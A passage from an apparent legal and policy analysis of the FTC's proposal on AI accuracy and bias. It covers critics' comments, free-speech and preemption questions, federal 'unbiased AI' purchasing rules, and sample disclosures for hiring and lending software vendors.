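Some of the proposal's critics accept its basic premises. Sayyed, who directed the FTC's Office of Policy Planning from 2018 to 2021, agrees that motive is irrelevant, that buried disclosures are inadequate and that the agency should treat deliberate steering differently from hallucination. A group of State Attorneys General (2026) agrees that consumers rely on AI companies' public statements.

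The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a national-security think tank, supports the proposal and wants it to go further. In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), it reports that state-aligned media are overrepresented in American models' answers about international conflicts, partly because such outlets publish a lot and don't charge readers. It wants companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on an adversarial government's material.

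That would stretch the theory a long way. The FTC is concerned with deliberate design, whereas a model that absorbs propaganda from the web has a data problem that its developer may not know about. FDD also suggests that companies that advertise accuracy should keep records of their main data sources to support the claim. That suggestion would fit ordinary advertising law better.

### What do users expect?

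Most of the theory depends on what companies have promised, and the evidence that they promised pure accuracy is weak. Sayyed regards slogans such as "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery, which the FTC normally ignores. He argues that the agency needs surveys or similar evidence for each company if it thinks people read a specific promise into these slogans. The 90% figure does not supply that evidence either. People may accept answers without checking because they trust the company to balance accuracy against safety and the law.

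The FTC concedes that AI systems usually pursue several objectives and that this often matches what consumers expect. It also admits in a footnote that the line may be difficult to draw, so companies have little guidance on which undisclosed aims are acceptable. Sayyed points out that the FTC's examples of improper steering all concern equity, disparate impact or left-wing ideology, while it exempts refusals on security grounds without asking whether users expect them. When a model refuses a request for safety reasons, the user also doesn't get what they asked for.

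The ACLU argues that reasonable people expect AI tools to obey anti-discrimination law, so a tool that complies cannot surprise them. This is persuasive for an employer that buys screening software, since the employer could be liable for what the software does. The survey that the ACLU cites is weaker support, because it found that 91% of British adults think AI systems *should* treat people fairly, which doesn't show what American users think the systems do. And a lender who expects the software to be legal still wouldn't know about the 45 extra defaults in the example, especially if the law did not require the correction that caused them.

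Accuracy is hard to define for many uses of AI. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), three digital-rights groups, argue in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future* (2026) that the concept suits systems that sort cases with a known right answer better than language models. A lender eventually learns who repaid, but Sayyed observes that no such record exists for advice about a marriage or a draft of a persuasive essay. He would limit the policy to things someone can check, such as whether a system consulted the sources it named or followed a constraint it claimed to follow.

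ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), another law firm's critique, says that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems. After its initial training, a language model continues text, whether or not the text is true. Developers have to steer it before it answers questions usefully, so there is no unsteered version to measure a distortion against.

### Free speech

The FTC presents its proposal as protecting truthful speech from state laws that would alter it. Many critics argue that the proposal itself threatens free speech. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, Noble and Tsukayama (2026) write that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The libertarian Cato Institute raises the same objection in its public comment on the proposal, although it agrees with the FTC that state AI laws threaten free speech. Cato also compares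 the proposal to the FTC's February 2026 warning to Apple News that its choice of stories might mislead readers.

The ACLU distinguishes expression from conduct. When a developer decides what its chatbot will write about politics, it makes an editorial choice, much as a newspaper does. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that the government may not regulate private speech to balance the marketplace of ideas. Rejecting a job applicant is conduct, which the state can regulate even if a language model produced the rejection as text. On this view, Colorado can forbid discriminatory hiring software, but the FTC can't regulate the slant of a chatbot's essays.

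The Supreme Court has not decided how much of this protection covers AI outputs, as Sayyed points out. The FTC would probably reply that it targets misleading commercial statements, which the First Amendment does not protect. That reply works well against a vendor that lies about how its credit score works, but less well if the agency first has to decide that an answer is ideological to find that the vendor misled anyone. Forced disclosure raises a similar problem. The government can require companies to state plain facts about a product, but it would have a weaker legal case for making them describe their own design choices as ideology.

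### Can the FTC override state law this way?

The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organisations urged the FTC (2026) to withdraw the proposal. EPIC also wants it withdrawn, and its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) focus on the agency's authority. EPIC argues that only Congress can make such a law, and that Congress has considered blocking state AI laws but has not done so. It adds that a company that ignores state consumer protections is more likely to deceive people than one that follows them.

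EPIC is right that a policy statement cannot cancel a state law. However, the FTC claims only that Section 5, which Congress passed, already overrides any state law that requires a company to deceive its customers. That general principle is hard to dispute, but it is difficult to find a state law that it would apply to.

Courts usually look for one of two conflicts. Either a company cannot obey both the state and federal laws, or the state law obstructs what Congress wanted to achieve. Sayyed argues that a company can obey both, because it can change its outputs as the state requires and tell its users that it has done so. The FTC itself says that adequate disclosure prevents the deception. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC might instead argue obstruction, on the grounds that state laws press developers into changes that are hard to explain fully. That claim is much weaker than showing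 that a company cannot obey both laws, and courts would judge it for themselves.

Colorado's law is now a weaker example for the FTC because the legislature dropped the broad duty of care that most clearly pressed developers to change outputs. Telling people that a system affected a decision, and explaining unfavourable decisions, makes deception less likely. The FTC still objects that AI companies could be liable for discrimination that results from how customers use their products.

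### When the government buys "unbiased" AI

Federal purchasing rules use "bias" in a different sense. In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which bars agencies from buying AI models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas", as Arnold & Porter quote it. Under the order's two "Unbiased AI Principles", language models must be truthful when users ask for facts or analysis, and they must be politically neutral, which rules out slanting answers towards what the order calls dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion.

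The White House budget office explained how to apply this in memo M-26-04, published the day Trump signed the order on state laws. Agencies must write the two principles into contracts for language models and collect basic documents from vendors, such as an acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model's design and tests. The July order also lets a vendor disclose ideological judgements instead of removing them all, for example by sharing the standing instructions it gives the model.

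None of this measures discrimination as employment law defines it. A model could describe both sides of the abortion debate evenly and still give lower scores to CVs with Black names. A model that gives identical CVs the same score could favour one party in every political answer. Anthropic's system cards rightly report political even-handedness separately from the BBQ test of stereotypes.

The two meanings can also conflict. The July order counts manipulating the representation of race or sex in a model's outputs as ideological. Suppose 40% of a country's doctors are women, and a developer adjusts an image generator so that half of the doctors it pictures are women. Someone worried about stereotypes might say this reduces bias, while a federal buyer might consider the adjustment itself biased.

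A vendor that has satisfied a federal agency should therefore be careful about advertising its model to employers as "unbiased". An employer could reasonably take the word to mean that the model treats applicants equally, and the vendor could be liable if it does not.

### What could a vendor say?

The proposal is compatible in principle with requiring evidence for bias-free claims. Under Section 5's ban on deception, a vendor that advertises no bias needs tests to support the claim, and a vendor that advertises the most accurate ranking shouldn't secretly provide a different one. The ACLU opposes the proposal but welcomes ordinary FTC action against false AI marketing, and cites its own complaint about Aon's hiring tests.

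The order against IntelliVision gives vendors a reason to look for differences between groups before they make claims about bias, but the proposal could make them nervous about fixing any differences they find, or about writing down why they fixed them. This would be bad for buyers, since an uncorrected model trained on biased ratings is also less accurate.

For the call-centre software, a vendor could satisfy both rules with a statement like this:

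> "Version 4 ranks applicants by the number of calls we predict they will resolve. Version 3 predicted managers' ratings, which were lower for women than for men who did the same work. In our March 2026 test on 4,000 new employees, version 4 more accurately predicted the number of calls resolved than version 3 did, for both women and men."

The statement gives the system's aim, the correction and the evidence, and it doesn't claim that the software is free of bias. The vendor should put a short version beside the rankings, where recruiters will see it, and keep the test data.

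Disclosure is harder for the vendor of the lending software. The vendor could say that the score also narrows the gap in approvals between groups, and that in testing this raised defaults from 90 to 120 per 900 loans. A lender that read this before buying would have little basis for claiming deception. But if the software used race to narrow the gap, the disclosure could become evidence of disparate treatment. Disclosing an unlawful correction doesn't make it lawful, and a vendor that fears a discrimination suit has a reason to describe the correction vaguely, which the FTC objects to.

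Where a correction is lawful, the vendor can reduce the risk by letting the deployer choose it. Lending software, for example, could show the lender the expected approvals and defaults under each setting. The output would then follow an objective that the user had set, so the FTC would have little basis for calling it deceptive. The lender would bear more responsibility for defending its choice under discrimination law.
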